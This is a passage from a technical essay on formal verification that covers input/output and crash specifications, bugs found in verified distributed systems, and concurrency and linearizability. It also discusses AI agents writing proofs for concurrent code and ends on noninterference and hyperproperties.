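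That explains why the old limit could be removed, but not why a parameter replaced it, and the June slides give no reason. The most likely reason is protection against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes a 10-megabyte ZIP file that expands to 281 terabytes. Decompressors that accept files from strangers therefore need a cap on their output. In the README for *lean-zip*, kim-em had already listed such a cap for whole-buffer decompression and warned that the streaming functions had none, so callers with untrusted data should track the total themselves. The parameter is probably not a response to the fuzzing, because the archive parser crashed while reading the compressed data, before there was any output to cap.

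The new theorem guarantees only that a large enough cap does not break decompression. A decompressor that ignored m would satisfy it, so if the cap is meant as protection, the theorem does not prove that it works. A further theorem could guarantee that any successful decompression produces at most m bytes. The code might still expand an entire zip bomb in memory before checking its size and returning an error. Ruling that out would require a bound on the memory in use at every step, which again requires a cost model.

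## Input, output and crashes

A limit on memory use does not stop a program from sending data somewhere else. This version of `Contains` returns the right answer and also adds the key to a log file:

```
method {:extern} AppendToLog(key: int)

method Contains(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == key
{
  AppendToLog(key);
  // the search, as before
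}
```

The attribute `{:extern}` tells Dafny that the body of `AppendToLog` is in another language, such as C#. Dafny accepts this `Contains` because the postcondition restricts only `found` and the frame condition protects only objects in the program's memory, not the file. The contract is still strong under the definition from Silva and colleagues, which does not count data sent to a disk, a screen or a network as output.

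Verified code usually interacts with the outside world through wrappers like `AppendToLog`, because nobody has verified the operating system along with it. The verifier cannot check a wrapper's body, so it assumes the wrapper's contract holds, and the contract of `AppendToLog` is empty. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers specify software, calls this the boundary problem, since even a perfectly verified core has to work with databases, parsers and caches that may have no proofs.

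Treating the file as extra memory would not be enough, because intermediate output matters as well as the final result. Penninckx, Jacobs and Piessens point out in *Sound, modular and compositional verification of the input/output behavior of programs* that a sorting routine may put the array in any state along the way as long as it ends up sorted, but a calculator should not display a wrong answer before the right one. Similarly, `Contains` can sort an array and restore it before returning, but it cannot undo output that someone has already read. Many programs that perform input and output are also meant to run indefinitely, so they never reach a postcondition.

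### Histories of events

The most direct remedy is a ghost history, a list of every event so far that exists only in the proof. In Dafny it can be a field of an object that stands for the outside world:

```
datatype Event = Wrote(key: int)

class World {
  ghost var events: seq<Event>
  constructor {:extern} ()
    requires false
  method {:extern} AppendToLog(key: int)
    requires Permitted(events + [Wrote(key)])
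    modifies this
    ensures events == old(events) + [Wrote(key)]
}
```

Writing to the log now counts as modifying a `World` object. The contract for `Contains` does not list a `World` among the objects it may modify, so Dafny rejects the logging call even if the caller passes one in. The `World` constructor has a precondition that can never be met, so `Contains` cannot create its own `World`. Otherwise it could create one and write to the log through it, because Dafny lets a method modify objects it has created.

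A method that should write to the log can have a postcondition about the history, such as "the history has grown by exactly one event, `Wrote(key)`". But Penninckx and colleagues object to an earlier system that worked this way, because a program that never returned could apparently perform any output. The `requires` line above prevents this. The programmer defines `Permitted`, a condition on histories, and the verifier must prove before each write that the history will still satisfy it afterwards.

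Histories become awkward when a program combines several libraries. A postcondition that lists every new event no longer holds if one of the libraries also prints a warning. The programmer has to decide how events from different libraries may mix, even if the libraries were developed independently.

### Permissions

Penninckx and colleagues avoid a global list by using separation logic. Their contracts grant permission for particular operations, in the same way that a time credit grants permission for one step. Consider a program that must beep twice before it turns on a laser. Leaving out the values that the operations return, its proof is:

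```
{token(T1) * beep(T1,T2) * beep(T2,T3) * laser_on(T3,T4)}
beep();
{token(T2) * beep(T2,T3) * laser_on(T3,T4)}
beep();
{token(T3) * laser_on(T3,T4)}
laser_on();
{token(T4)}
```

T1 to T4 are points in the permitted order of events, and the token marks the current one. `beep(T1,T2)` permits one beep when the token is at T1. The beep uses up the permission and moves the token to T2. The program cannot turn on the laser first, because that requires the token to be at T3, and it cannot beep a third time, because it has no beep permission left. It can return only when the token is at T4, after all three operations.

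The precondition describes the intended behavior, so it also restricts a program that never returns. If the precondition of `Contains` includes no permissions, `Contains` cannot write to a log.

Permissions can also depend on input. This precondition allows a program to read a number and then write the same number:

```
token(T1) * read(T1, X, T2) * write(T2, X, T3)
```

X stands for whatever the program reads. Replacing both occurrences of X with 5 would make the contract much weaker than it looks, because it would then assume that the input is 5. If the environment supplied anything else, the rules would allow the program to perform any operations from then on.

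Other constructs let two sequences of operations interleave in any order, or let a permission repeat forever, which a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on needs. But the method cannot prove that a nonterminating program ever does anything. A server that loops forever without any input or output meets its contract, because it performs no forbidden operation.

Penninckx and colleagues checked their examples with VeriFast. One program copies its input to two outputs and has 24 lines of C and 54 lines of annotations. Another prints every file named in a list and has 20 lines of C and 90 lines of annotations. They left a large case study to future work, so these examples show that the method works but not how well it scales.

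### Interaction trees

Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, represent the program's whole behavior as a mathematical object. An interaction tree has three kinds of node:

- `Ret r` ends the program with result r.
- `Tau t` takes one silent step and continues as the tree t.
- `Vis e k` performs the event e, such as reading a number, and passes the environment's response to the function k, which gives the rest of the tree.

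The tree branches at a `Vis` node because the program may continue differently for each response. It can also be infinite, so it can describe a program that runs forever. One of Xia and colleagues' examples repeats every number it receives:

```
echo = Vis Input (fun x => Vis (Output x) (fun _ => echo))
```

A specification can be a tree too, and the proof then shows that the program's tree is equivalent to it. The usual equivalence ignores finitely many silent steps but not infinitely many, so a program that reads a number and then loops silently is not equivalent to `echo`. The proof therefore guarantees a response to every input, which permissions cannot do. For `Contains`, the specification is `Ret` with the correct answer. The version that writes to a log has a `Vis` node before its `Ret`, so the proof fails.

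In *From C to Interaction Trees*, Koh, Xia and colleagues (2018) used interaction trees to verify a networked server written in C. Their specification describes acceptable behavior as if the server dealt with one client at a time, which makes it easier to read than the code. The proof relies on axioms about how the operating system behaves, so an error in those axioms could invalidate the result.

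Equivalence can be too strict when several behaviors are acceptable. *Choice Trees* (2022) extends interaction trees to programs that make unspecified choices, and *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) extends them to events that involve functions or other programs.

### Effect types

`Contains` should perform no input or output, so it doesn't need all this machinery. An effect type specifies which kinds of event a function may perform, and an ordinary type checker enforces it without a proof. In Haskell, a search function with result type `Bool` may only compute an answer, while one that also writes to a file has result type `IO Bool`. (`unsafePerformIO` bypasses this restriction, but a reviewer can search for it.) The type of an interaction tree similarly names the set of possible events. Xia and colleagues' library includes an empty set, and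 a program whose type names that set can only return a result or loop forever.

Effect types are coarse. A function of type `IO Bool` can write one line to a log or delete every file its user owns. A more precise type might allow writing but not deleting, though ordinary effect types do not limit what the function writes or in what order.

| Method | What it can restrict | Restricts runs that never return | Can require a response in such runs |
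|---|---|---|---|
| History, checked on return | Kind, content and order of events | No | No |
| History, checked before each event | Kind, content and order of events | Yes | No |
| Permissions | Kind, content and order of events | Yes | No |
| Equivalence to an interaction tree | Kind, content and order of events | Yes | Yes |
| Effect type | Kind of events | Yes | No |

### Losing power before the postcondition

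Renaming a file takes several writes to the disk. If the power fails after the file system has created the new name but before it has removed the old one, the file has two names. The postcondition of `rename` excludes this state, but it applies only when `rename` returns, and the power failure prevents that. A termination proof doesn't help, because it assumes that the machine keeps running.

Chen, Ziegler and colleagues (2015), in *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, add a crash condition to each contract. It describes every state the disk could be in if the machine stopped partway through. They also specify a recovery procedure, which runs after each reboot.

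To write crash conditions, they need a realistic model of a disk. Disks hold recent writes in a buffer and may save them in a different order, so the model gives each block a last-written value and a set of earlier values that could still be there after a crash. Suppose a block safely holds 7, and a program writes 8 and then 9:

```
                 last written    earlier values    possible after a crash
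at the start          7              none              7
write 8               8              7                 7 or 8
write 9               9              7, 8              7, 8 or 9
sync                  9              none              9
```

The `sync` operation waits until the disk has saved the last-written value. Under the crash condition for a single write of v, either the block is unchanged, or v is now the last-written value and the previous one has been added to the earlier values.

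Many operations must change two blocks together. Creating a file, for instance, means reserving a record for it and entering its name in a directory, and a crash between the two would lose the record. FSCQ makes such changes through a log:

1. Write the new contents of both blocks to the log, then sync.
2. Write a commit record, then sync.
3. Write the new contents to the blocks themselves, then sync.
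4. Clear the commit record, then sync.

After a reboot, the recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it copies the contents from the log to the blocks and clears the record. Otherwise it leaves the blocks alone. If step 1 did not end with a sync, the disk might save the commit record before the log, and recovery could then overwrite both blocks with whatever the log contained before.

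Recovery can also crash, so its crash condition has to imply its own precondition. Recovery can then run again from whatever state the crash left. With that proved, the contract for the two-block change guarantees that both blocks are new if the operation returns without a crash. If the machine crashes, both blocks are new or both are old once recovery finishes.

FSCQ wraps every system call in a transaction of this kind. Its theorems, checked in Coq, guarantee that the file system recovers correctly after any sequence of crashes and reboots, and that the effects of a completed call are on the disk. FSCQ was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covered crashes. The code, proofs and supporting libraries come to about 31,000 lines and took several researchers a year and a half. The file system in xv6, a teaching operating system, is similar and has about 3,000 lines of C.

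The guarantee holds only if the disk behaves like the model. The disk must save each block completely or not at all, which Chen and colleagues believe is true of many disks when a block is one sector. A sync must not return before the data is saved. Every fault must stop the machine, so the proof does not cover a disk that silently corrupts a block and keeps going.

The specification also allows `rename` to fail at any time, returning an error and leaving the files unchanged, so a `rename` that always fails would satisfy its contract. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since FSCQ may report that the disk is full when it is not.

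FSCQ also relies on the Haskell compiler and on a Haskell driver that connects it to Linux, neither of which has been proved correct. Chen and colleagues tested the whole system on 320 disk states that a crash could leave behind, and it recovered properly from all of them. But in 2018 other researchers tested file systems with simulated crashes and found that FSCQ could lose data that a program had explicitly asked it to save. The cause was an optimization in the unverified code between Haskell and C.

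### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers, so that the service survives if some servers crash. Chapar is a replicated database. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote down assumptions that might be false, and tested them. They built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others.

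They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the interface to the operating system and network) | 11 | Server crashes, lost data, wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incorrect program could pass, or verification fails to run |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the distributed protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching specifically for them. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked. The clustering of bugs at the boundary is weaker evidence, because the study excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier.

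Five of the shim-layer bugs involved communication. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the first. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate packet could overwrite newer data with older data.

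Three bugs, all in Verdi, involved the disk. Every 1,000 events, Verdi replaced its saved snapshot of the data, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data. A crash condition for the snapshot code would have exposed the bug, since no recovery procedure could restore the data after such a crash. Chen and colleagues had noted in 2015 that Verdi assumed, without proof, that its state would survive a reboot.

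The other three involved resource limits. In one, code generated from a verified function ran out of stack when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's proof placed no limit on stack use.

Because of one of the tool bugs, IronFleet's build tool could report that verification had succeeded when the prover had crashed, even for a program that asserted `false`, and then compile the program.

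One of the specification bugs is that IronFleet's specification does not require each request to take effect exactly once. Networks can duplicate messages, and clients resend requests that get no reply, so servers must recognize repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's check for repeats by changing only seven lines, and the code still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved in Dafny that the result allowed a single request to leave the counter in any state.

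IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this. In their view, linearizability, the property they had proved, did not include exactly-once execution, and the application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still considered it a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to execute each request once.

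This specification described the requests that the servers executed, but it was too weak to rule out duplicates. A stronger version could have required each request to appear at most once in the history of executed requests, and the altered servers would then have failed verification. To help developers find such omissions, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the program still verifies. In tests on three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 18 attempts to remove the duplicate check from the first, 377 from the second and 8,015 from the third.

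## Concurrency

IronFleet proves linearizability, a property of services that several clients use at once. Such services need a new kind of specification because the triple {P} C {Q} relates only the states before and after C, not those in between. In a program with one thread, nothing else can read memory until C finishes, but when several threads share memory, another thread may read or change it while C is running.

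The commands `x := x + 2` and `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` satisfy the same triples. If x starts at 0, however, only the second lets another thread see x equal to 1.

### Two interleavings

An interleaving is an order in which the steps of several threads run. Suppose `increment` has the postcondition `count == old(count) + 1`, and the compiled code first loads `count` and then stores the sum. Two threads call it at about the same time:

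```
                                count
start                             0
thread 1:  r1 := count            0      r1 = 0
thread 2:  r2 := count            0      r2 = 0
thread 2:  count := r2 + 1        1
thread 1:  count := r1 + 1        1
```

Both calls return, but the counter has gone up by only 1. The four steps have six possible interleavings, and four of them lose an update. The total is right only if one call finishes before the other starts. The sequential proof of `increment` assumes that `count` keeps its value between the load and the store.

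A `Contains` that copies the array, sorts it, searches it and then restores it from the copy can also go wrong. It meets its sequential contract, including `modifies a` and `ensures a[..] == old(a[..])`. Let the array hold exam scores again:

```
                                     a
start                                [90, 100, 70]
thread 1:  copies a, then sorts it   [70, 90, 100]
thread 2:  reads a[0]                [70, 90, 100]    gets 70
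thread 1:  finds 100, restores a     [90, 100, 70]
```

Student 0 scored 90, but thread 2 reports 70. The damage can also be permanent. Suppose thread 2 calls `Contains` while the array is sorted, so it saves a sorted copy. Thread 1 restores the original order and returns, and then thread 2 writes its sorted copy back. Each call has left the array as it was when that call began, so both postconditions hold, but the scores now belong to the wrong students.

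### Data races, atomicity and linearizability

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no synchronization orders the two accesses. Both examples contain data races. In C and in unsafe Rust, a data race is undefined behavior, so it can have worse effects than a lost update.

Replacing the plain accesses with atomic ones, `r := atomic_load(count); atomic_store(count, r + 1)`, removes the data race, because the language allows atomic accesses to run at the same time. The same interleaving still loses an update. An operation is atomic if no other thread can see or disturb it halfway. The load and the store are each atomic, but the whole increment is not, because another thread can change `count` between them.

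The original `Contains`, which only reads the array, can also fail without a data race. Suppose it is looking for 7 while another thread moves the 7 to the front, and every access is atomic:

```
                                   a
start                              [0, 7]
Contains reads a[0] and sees 0     [0, 7]
mover writes a[0] := 7             [7, 7]
mover writes a[1] := 0             [7, 0]
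Contains reads a[1] and sees 0     [7, 0]
```

`Contains` returns false, although 7 was in the array at every moment.

Linearizability rules this out. Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), require each operation to appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. Their formal definition uses a history, the list of all calls and returns in the order they happened. A history is linearizable if it passes this test:

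1. For each unfinished call, either add a return, as if the call had taken effect, or delete the call, as if it had not.
2. Arrange the calls in a one-at-a-time order in which every result is one that the sequential contract allows.
3. If one call returned before another began, keep them in that order.

Sequential contracts therefore remain useful, because they determine which one-at-a-time orders are legal. For the `Contains` that missed the 7, no legal order exists.

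Sequential consistency, an older condition from Lamport, replaces the third requirement with a weaker one, that each thread's own calls stay in order. Suppose thread A adds x to an empty queue and returns. Thread B then adds y, removes the first item, and gets y. Sequential consistency permits this because B's calls can be ordered before A's, but linearizability forbids it because A's call returned before B's calls began. Herlihy and Wing also prove that a system is linearizable whenever each object in it is, so programmers can verify objects separately. Sequential consistency lacks this property, so two queues can each be sequentially consistent even though the program using both is not.

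The easiest way to prove linearizability is to identify the step at which each operation takes effect. Herlihy and Wing describe a queue for which no fixed step works. To add an item, a thread reserves the next slot in an array and then stores the item there. To remove one, a thread scans from slot 1 and takes the first item it finds. Suppose thread A reserves slot 1 for x and pauses, while thread B reserves slot 2, stores y there and returns. Thread C then removes an item. It gets x if A has stored it by the time C checks slot 1, and y otherwise. The order of the two additions therefore depends on what happens after B has returned.

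Their proof therefore maps each state of the array to a set of possible queues instead of a single queue. A sequential invariant only has to hold between operations, but a busy concurrent queue may always have an operation in progress, so the proof also requires the invariant to hold after every step.

### Progress

Linearizability allows an operation to never return. If every call to `increment` runs `while true do skip`, the history contains only unfinished calls. The definition lets us delete all of them, which leaves an empty history, and an empty history is legal.

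Herlihy and Wing prove that linearizability never forces a call to wait, provided the operation is defined in every state. For any such unfinished call, there is always some return that would keep the history linearizable. But the implementation may never produce it, and they note that a particular implementation can still block or deadlock. Linearizability is a safety property, so a specification has to state progress separately. Four terms describe progress or the lack of it:

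- Deadlock: each thread in a group waits for another in the group, so none of them can continue.
- Starvation: one thread never finishes its operation, although others keep finishing theirs.
- Lock-freedom: as long as threads keep taking steps, some thread finishes its operation after finitely many of them, even if other threads have stopped.
- Wait-freedom: every thread finishes in a finite number of its own steps, whatever the speed of the others. This definition comes from Herlihy's *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991).

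Different ways of incrementing a counter illustrate all of these terms. In the table, `cas(count, r, r + 1)` is a compare-and-swap, which atomically checks whether `count` still equals `r` and, if so, sets `count` to `r + 1`.

| How the threads increment | Data race | Linearizable | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count := count + 1` | Yes | No | No guarantee in C |
| Atomic load, then atomic store | No | No | Wait-free |
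| `while true do skip` | No | Yes | None |
| One thread locks A then B, the other B then A | No | Yes | Can deadlock |
| Every thread takes one simple spinlock | No | Yes | A thread can starve |
| `repeat r := atomic_load(count) until cas(count, r, r + 1)` | No | Yes | Lock-free, but a thread can starve |
| `fetch_add(count, 1)`, one atomic instruction | No | Yes | Wait-free |

The compare-and-swap loop is lock-free because an attempt fails only if another thread's increment has just succeeded. A particular thread can still fail on every attempt. The spinlock version is not lock-free because if the thread holding the lock stops, the other threads wait forever.

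*Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) defines deadlock freedom to mean that in every state of a running program, at least one thread can take a step. An invariant can establish deadlock freedom, but starvation freedom is a liveness property, and proving it requires a decreasing measure.

### Proving concurrent contracts

In 1983 Jones proposed adding two conditions to a contract. The rely describes the changes that other threads may make, and the guarantee describes the changes that this thread may make. The proof then has three extra obligations:

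- Every claim about the state must remain true after any change the rely permits.
- Every step of the thread must satisfy its guarantee.
- Each thread's guarantee must imply the rely of every other thread.

If a thread reading exam scores relies on other threads not changing `a`, then `Contains` must guarantee that none of its steps changes `a`. The original loop meets this guarantee. The sorting version breaks it with the first write that changes an element, even though it later restores `a`.

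The postcondition that the counter `count` is one more than when a thread started does not remain true if other threads may increment it too. If the rely condition is only that `count` never decreases, each thread can prove that `count` went up by at least 1. To prove the exact total, the programmer adds ghost variables `n1` and `n2`, one per thread, to count each thread's completed increments. The invariant is `count == n1 + n2`, and each thread relies on being the only one that changes its ghost variable. When both threads have finished, `n1` and `n2` are both 1, so `count` is 2. The proof fails for the version that loses updates, because that version can store an out-of-date sum, which would break the invariant.

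Concurrent separation logic puts shared memory inside an invariant, and threads take it out when they need it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, use this method to verify xv6, the teaching operating system. For a lock at address l that protects some memory P, a simplified form of their invariant is:

```
(l ↦ 0 * P)  or  (l ↦ 1)
```

When the lock is free, l holds 0 and the invariant owns P. To acquire the lock, a thread atomically swaps 1 into l and looks at the old value. If it was 0, the thread takes P out of the invariant. If it was 1, the thread gets nothing and tries again. Releasing the lock puts P back and sets l to 0. Between acquiring and releasing the lock, the thread is the only owner of P, so its proof can proceed as if no other thread existed.

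The choice of P determines what the proof establishes. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's example of a counter, P is "`count` holds some value". This excludes data races, but code that resets the counter to 0 would also satisfy it. Here too, proving the total requires ghost variables. If P requires `a` to hold the scores in their original order, `Contains` may sort the array while it holds the lock, as long as it restores the order before releasing it.

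The compare-and-swap loop has no lock, so no thread ever owns `count` for a whole call. The ordinary triple {count ↦ v} increment() {count ↦ v + 1} is therefore useless to threads that share the counter. Iris, a framework for concurrent separation logic that *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) dates to 2015, offers logically atomic triples for such code. Using angle brackets, a simplified one for the counter is:

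```
⟨ v.  count ↦ v ⟩   increment()   ⟨ count ↦ v + 1, and the result is v ⟩
```

Under this specification, other threads may change `count` while `increment` runs. At one instant during the call, `count` holds some value v, and `increment` changes it to v + 1. The call later returns v. A caller can keep `count` in a shared invariant and treat the call as a single atomic instruction. In the proof of the loop, each failed attempt leaves `count` unchanged, and the call takes effect at the successful compare-and-swap.

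Kaashoek and Zeldovich specify the atomic swap instruction similarly. The caller's proof supplies a callback that opens the invariant at the moment of the swap, lends out the memory cell, and closes the invariant with the new value. They use the same pattern for file-system calls. Ordinary Iris proofs establish only partial correctness, so `while true do skip` would also satisfy the logically atomic triple.

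### Weak memory

Every interleaving so far has assumed that memory itself is sequentially consistent, meaning that the threads' reads and writes behave as if they ran one at a time in a single order. Real processors often break this assumption. A standard demonstration is the store-buffering test, in which x and y start at 0:

```
thread 1          thread 2
x := 1            y := 1
r1 := y           r2 := x
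```

Under sequential consistency, r1 and r2 cannot both be 0. If r1 is 0, thread 1 read y before thread 2 wrote to it. Thread 1 had already set x to 1, and thread 2 reads x only after writing y, so r2 must be 1. On common processors, however, both can be 0. Each core puts its writes in a buffer and continues, so both reads can happen before either write has reached shared memory.

In some locks, each of two threads sets its own flag to 1 and enters the protected code if the other thread's flag is 0. Assuming sequential consistency, one can correctly prove that the two threads never enter together, but on hardware with store buffers both can read 0 and enter.

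To prevent this, the programmer puts a fence, an instruction that orders memory accesses, between the write and the read in each thread. The memory model in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof shows why this works. Memory is a log of writes, and each core has a timestamp marking how much of the log its reads must reflect. Suppose the log contains x := 1 at position 1 and y := 1 at position 2. Without fences, both timestamps can still be 0, so each core may read the old value of the variable the other wrote. A fence raises a core's timestamp to the position of its own latest write. Thread 2's timestamp becomes 2, so its read of x must return 1.

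Most shared data in xv6 is easier to handle because a spinlock protects it. The atomic swap that acquires the lock moves the core's timestamp to the end of the log, so the thread holding the lock sees the latest values. Its proof can therefore treat memory as sequentially consistent.

Porting the rest of the proofs from sequential consistency was harder. An AI agent working on xv6's buffer cache spent about two days finding flaws in its own design and revising it. Two other agents then reviewed the design about ten times over a few hours, and the original agent then finished the proofs in about two hours.

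Weak memory also held up the campaign to verify Rust's standard library. Cook and colleagues report that two of the campaign's 29 challenges concern concurrency, one on atomic types and one on `Arc`, a pointer that several threads can share. Neither has an accepted solution. They say the main difficulty is specifying and verifying lock-free data structures under weak memory.

### What Rust's type system excludes

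Safe Rust has no data races, because its borrowing rules also apply across threads. The compiler therefore rejects a program in which two threads both run `count += 1` on a plain shared integer. For the same reason, the `Contains` that sorts its array is harmless if it takes the array as `&mut`.

However, the compiler accepts programs that have no data races but have other concurrency bugs. For example, it accepts a counter that loses updates because it uses a separate atomic load and store, and two threads that take the same two locks in opposite orders.

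Unsafe code can bring data races back. In December 2025 the Linux kernel project published CVE-2025-68260, the first entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for Rust code in the kernel, according to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*. The bug was in Binder, a driver that handles communication between parts of Android. An unsafe operation removed an item from a node's list, and a comment justified it by saying that the item was always either in that list or in no list. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes how another function broke this rule:

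1. It took the lock on the node's list.
2. It moved all the items to a temporary list of its own.
3. It released the lock.
4. It went through the temporary list.

During the last step, another thread could remove an item that it believed was in the original list. Both threads could then change the same pointers at once and corrupt memory. The comment was true before and after the function ran, but false in between. The developers fixed the bug by taking items directly off the original list. According to It's FOSS, the bug could only cause crashes, but OSV's severity score of 7.8 out of 10 is also based on a high impact on confidentiality and integrity.

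### Verified concurrent code from AI models

Much of the recent evidence concerns models that write proofs for code that people wrote. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of the proofs from concurrent Rust programs verified with Verus, including locks, queues and a memory allocator. Four coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna had to fill the gaps without changing the code or its specifications. They filled 75–85% of 75 small gaps, but repaired only 29–47% of 17 modules with several gaps each. All seven small gaps that no agent filled involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later filled five of them, so some of these failures reflect the model used rather than a general limit.

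The tasks cover proofs that an atomic operation preserves the invariant linking a shared value to the protocol's state, and proofs that each transition of the protocol preserves the protocol's invariants. Both are safety properties, so the results don't show whether agents can prove freedom from starvation. Ribeiro and colleagues leave weak memory and writing executable code to future work.

The xv6 project is much larger. It took 102 days, and agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The proofs uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including a race in deleting files. The kernel marked a file's record on disk as free slightly before it dropped its last reference to the copy in memory. If another process reused the record for a new file and deleted that file during this gap, neither process freed the record, and it stayed lost until the next reboot.

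Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents "not good at reasoning about concurrency". People had to decide which invariants to use and which functions own which memory. Once those were clear, the agents wrote the proofs effectively. Ioannidis, Swamy and Ebner (2026), in *Proofs Promptly*, report a similar division of labor, in which the human expert supplied a key invariant, among other things.

In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) used models to write Rust for all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and then verified the code in Verus. Parallel algorithms of this kind usually divide the data so that no two threads change the same part, which makes them easier to specify than a lock-free queue.

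Some projects address progress, but for abstract models of programs rather than executable code. *CIR+CVN* (2026) uses language models to turn an English description into a concurrency model, which a checker searches for deadlocks and lost signals. For livelock, in which threads keep running without making progress, the checker gives only a warning. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a set of proof tasks for algorithms written in the specification language TLA+, includes safety and liveness targets for two ticket locks, which serve threads in order of arrival. Those targets are outside its main evaluation.

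The xv6 theorem doesn't cover progress. It specifies which console output is legal after a user types a command such as `echo hello world`, but a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest checking that xv6 responds by running it in an emulator and typing the command.

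## Noninterference and properties that compare runs

Every property so far can be judged from one run of a program at a time, but secrecy usually cannot. If a program prints 0, nobody can tell from that run whether it always prints 0 or printed a secret that happened to be 0. To find out, we need a second run with a different secret.

### Two runs that agree on public inputs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*, and most later work builds on their definition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands users give a system, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Noninterference requires every user in the second group to see the same output after w as after purge(w). In one of their examples,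 the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with a user u. So if F did not exist at the start, the system must always report to u that F doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

For a program that takes inputs and returns a result, the usual definition divides the inputs into public and secret ones:

```
for all runs t1 and t2:
    public_inputs(t1) = public_inputs(t2)
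    implies  public_outputs(t1) = public_outputs(t2)
```

The secret inputs of the two runs may differ. (The double call that Silva and colleagues use to certify strong contracts also compares two runs, but it gives both of them the same inputs.)

A functional contract can imply noninterference. The contract for `Contains` fixes the answer once `a` and `key` are known, so if both are public, the answer cannot depend on a secret stored elsewhere. But no postcondition is equivalent to noninterference. Three programs that read a secret bit h show why:

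```
              when h = 0     when h = 1
out := 0      prints 0       prints 0       secure
out := 1      prints 1       prints 1       secure
out := h      prints 0       prints 1       leaks h
```

If noninterference were a trace property, there would be a set of acceptable runs, and a program would be secure if and only if all its runs were in that set. The first two programs are secure, so the set must contain all four of their runs. Both runs of the third program are among those four, so it would be secure too. But the third program is not secure, so no such set exists.

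### Hyperproperties and k-safety

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named properties of this kind and developed a theory of them. A trace property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs. Since they model a program as the set of its runs, a hyperproperty is in effect a set of acceptable programs. Some hyperproperties don't involve secrets. For example, "the mean response time within each run is under a second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under a second" is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

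It is useful to classify hyperproperties by how many runs it takes to demonstrate a violation. For a k-safety hyperproperty, k partial runs are always enough, and nothing the program does later or in other runs can undo the violation. Ordinary safety properties have k = 1, and noninterference for deterministic programs that always return has k = 2. For larger k, *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) lists transitivity, which involves three runs, and associativity, which involves four.

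Limits on the size of a leak also fit this scheme. One common measure is how much a program's output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If the chance doubles, the program has leaked one bit. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) shows that a limit of q bits on this measure is a k-safety hyperproperty with k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1. For q = 3, nine runs with the same public input and nine different outputs prove that a program exceeds the limit. For q = 0, k is 2, as for noninterference.

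For some hyperproperties, no k is large enough. The same work shows this for a limit on the leak measured by Shannon entropy, which averages over all secrets. Clarkson and Schneider give another example, a system that splits secrets into shares and must never reveal all the shares of any secret. If each run can output one share, a violation for a secret with k shares takes k runs, and the policy covers secrets with any number of shares.

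### Proving a two-run property with a one-run verifier

Verifiers based on Hoare logic reason about one run of one program. Self-composition turns a claim about two runs into a claim about one. It joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, so that a single run of the combined program contains two runs of the original. *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) describes the technique in detail. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that a program satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty if and only if k copies of it running side by side satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property.

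This four-line program adds up a public array m of length n. It starts from a secret number h, so that the intermediate totals do not show the true sum, and subtracts h at the end:

```
1   s := h;
2   i := 0;
3   while i < n { s := s + m[i];  i := i + 1; }
4   out := s - h;
```

The simplest self-composition runs the copy after the original. The precondition is that `m == m'` and `n == n'`, with no assumption relating `h` and `h'`, and the postcondition is `out == out'`. To prove the postcondition, the verifier needs an invariant for the first loop that gives the exact value of `s` as `h` plus the sum of the first `i` elements. The second loop needs the same invariant with primed variables. The proof therefore has to establish what the program computes, although the claim is only that the two runs agree on `out`.

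A product program interleaves the copies instead. Here they run in lock step:

```
s := h;  s' := h';
i := 0;  i' := 0;
while i < n
  invariant i == i' && s - h == s' - h'
{
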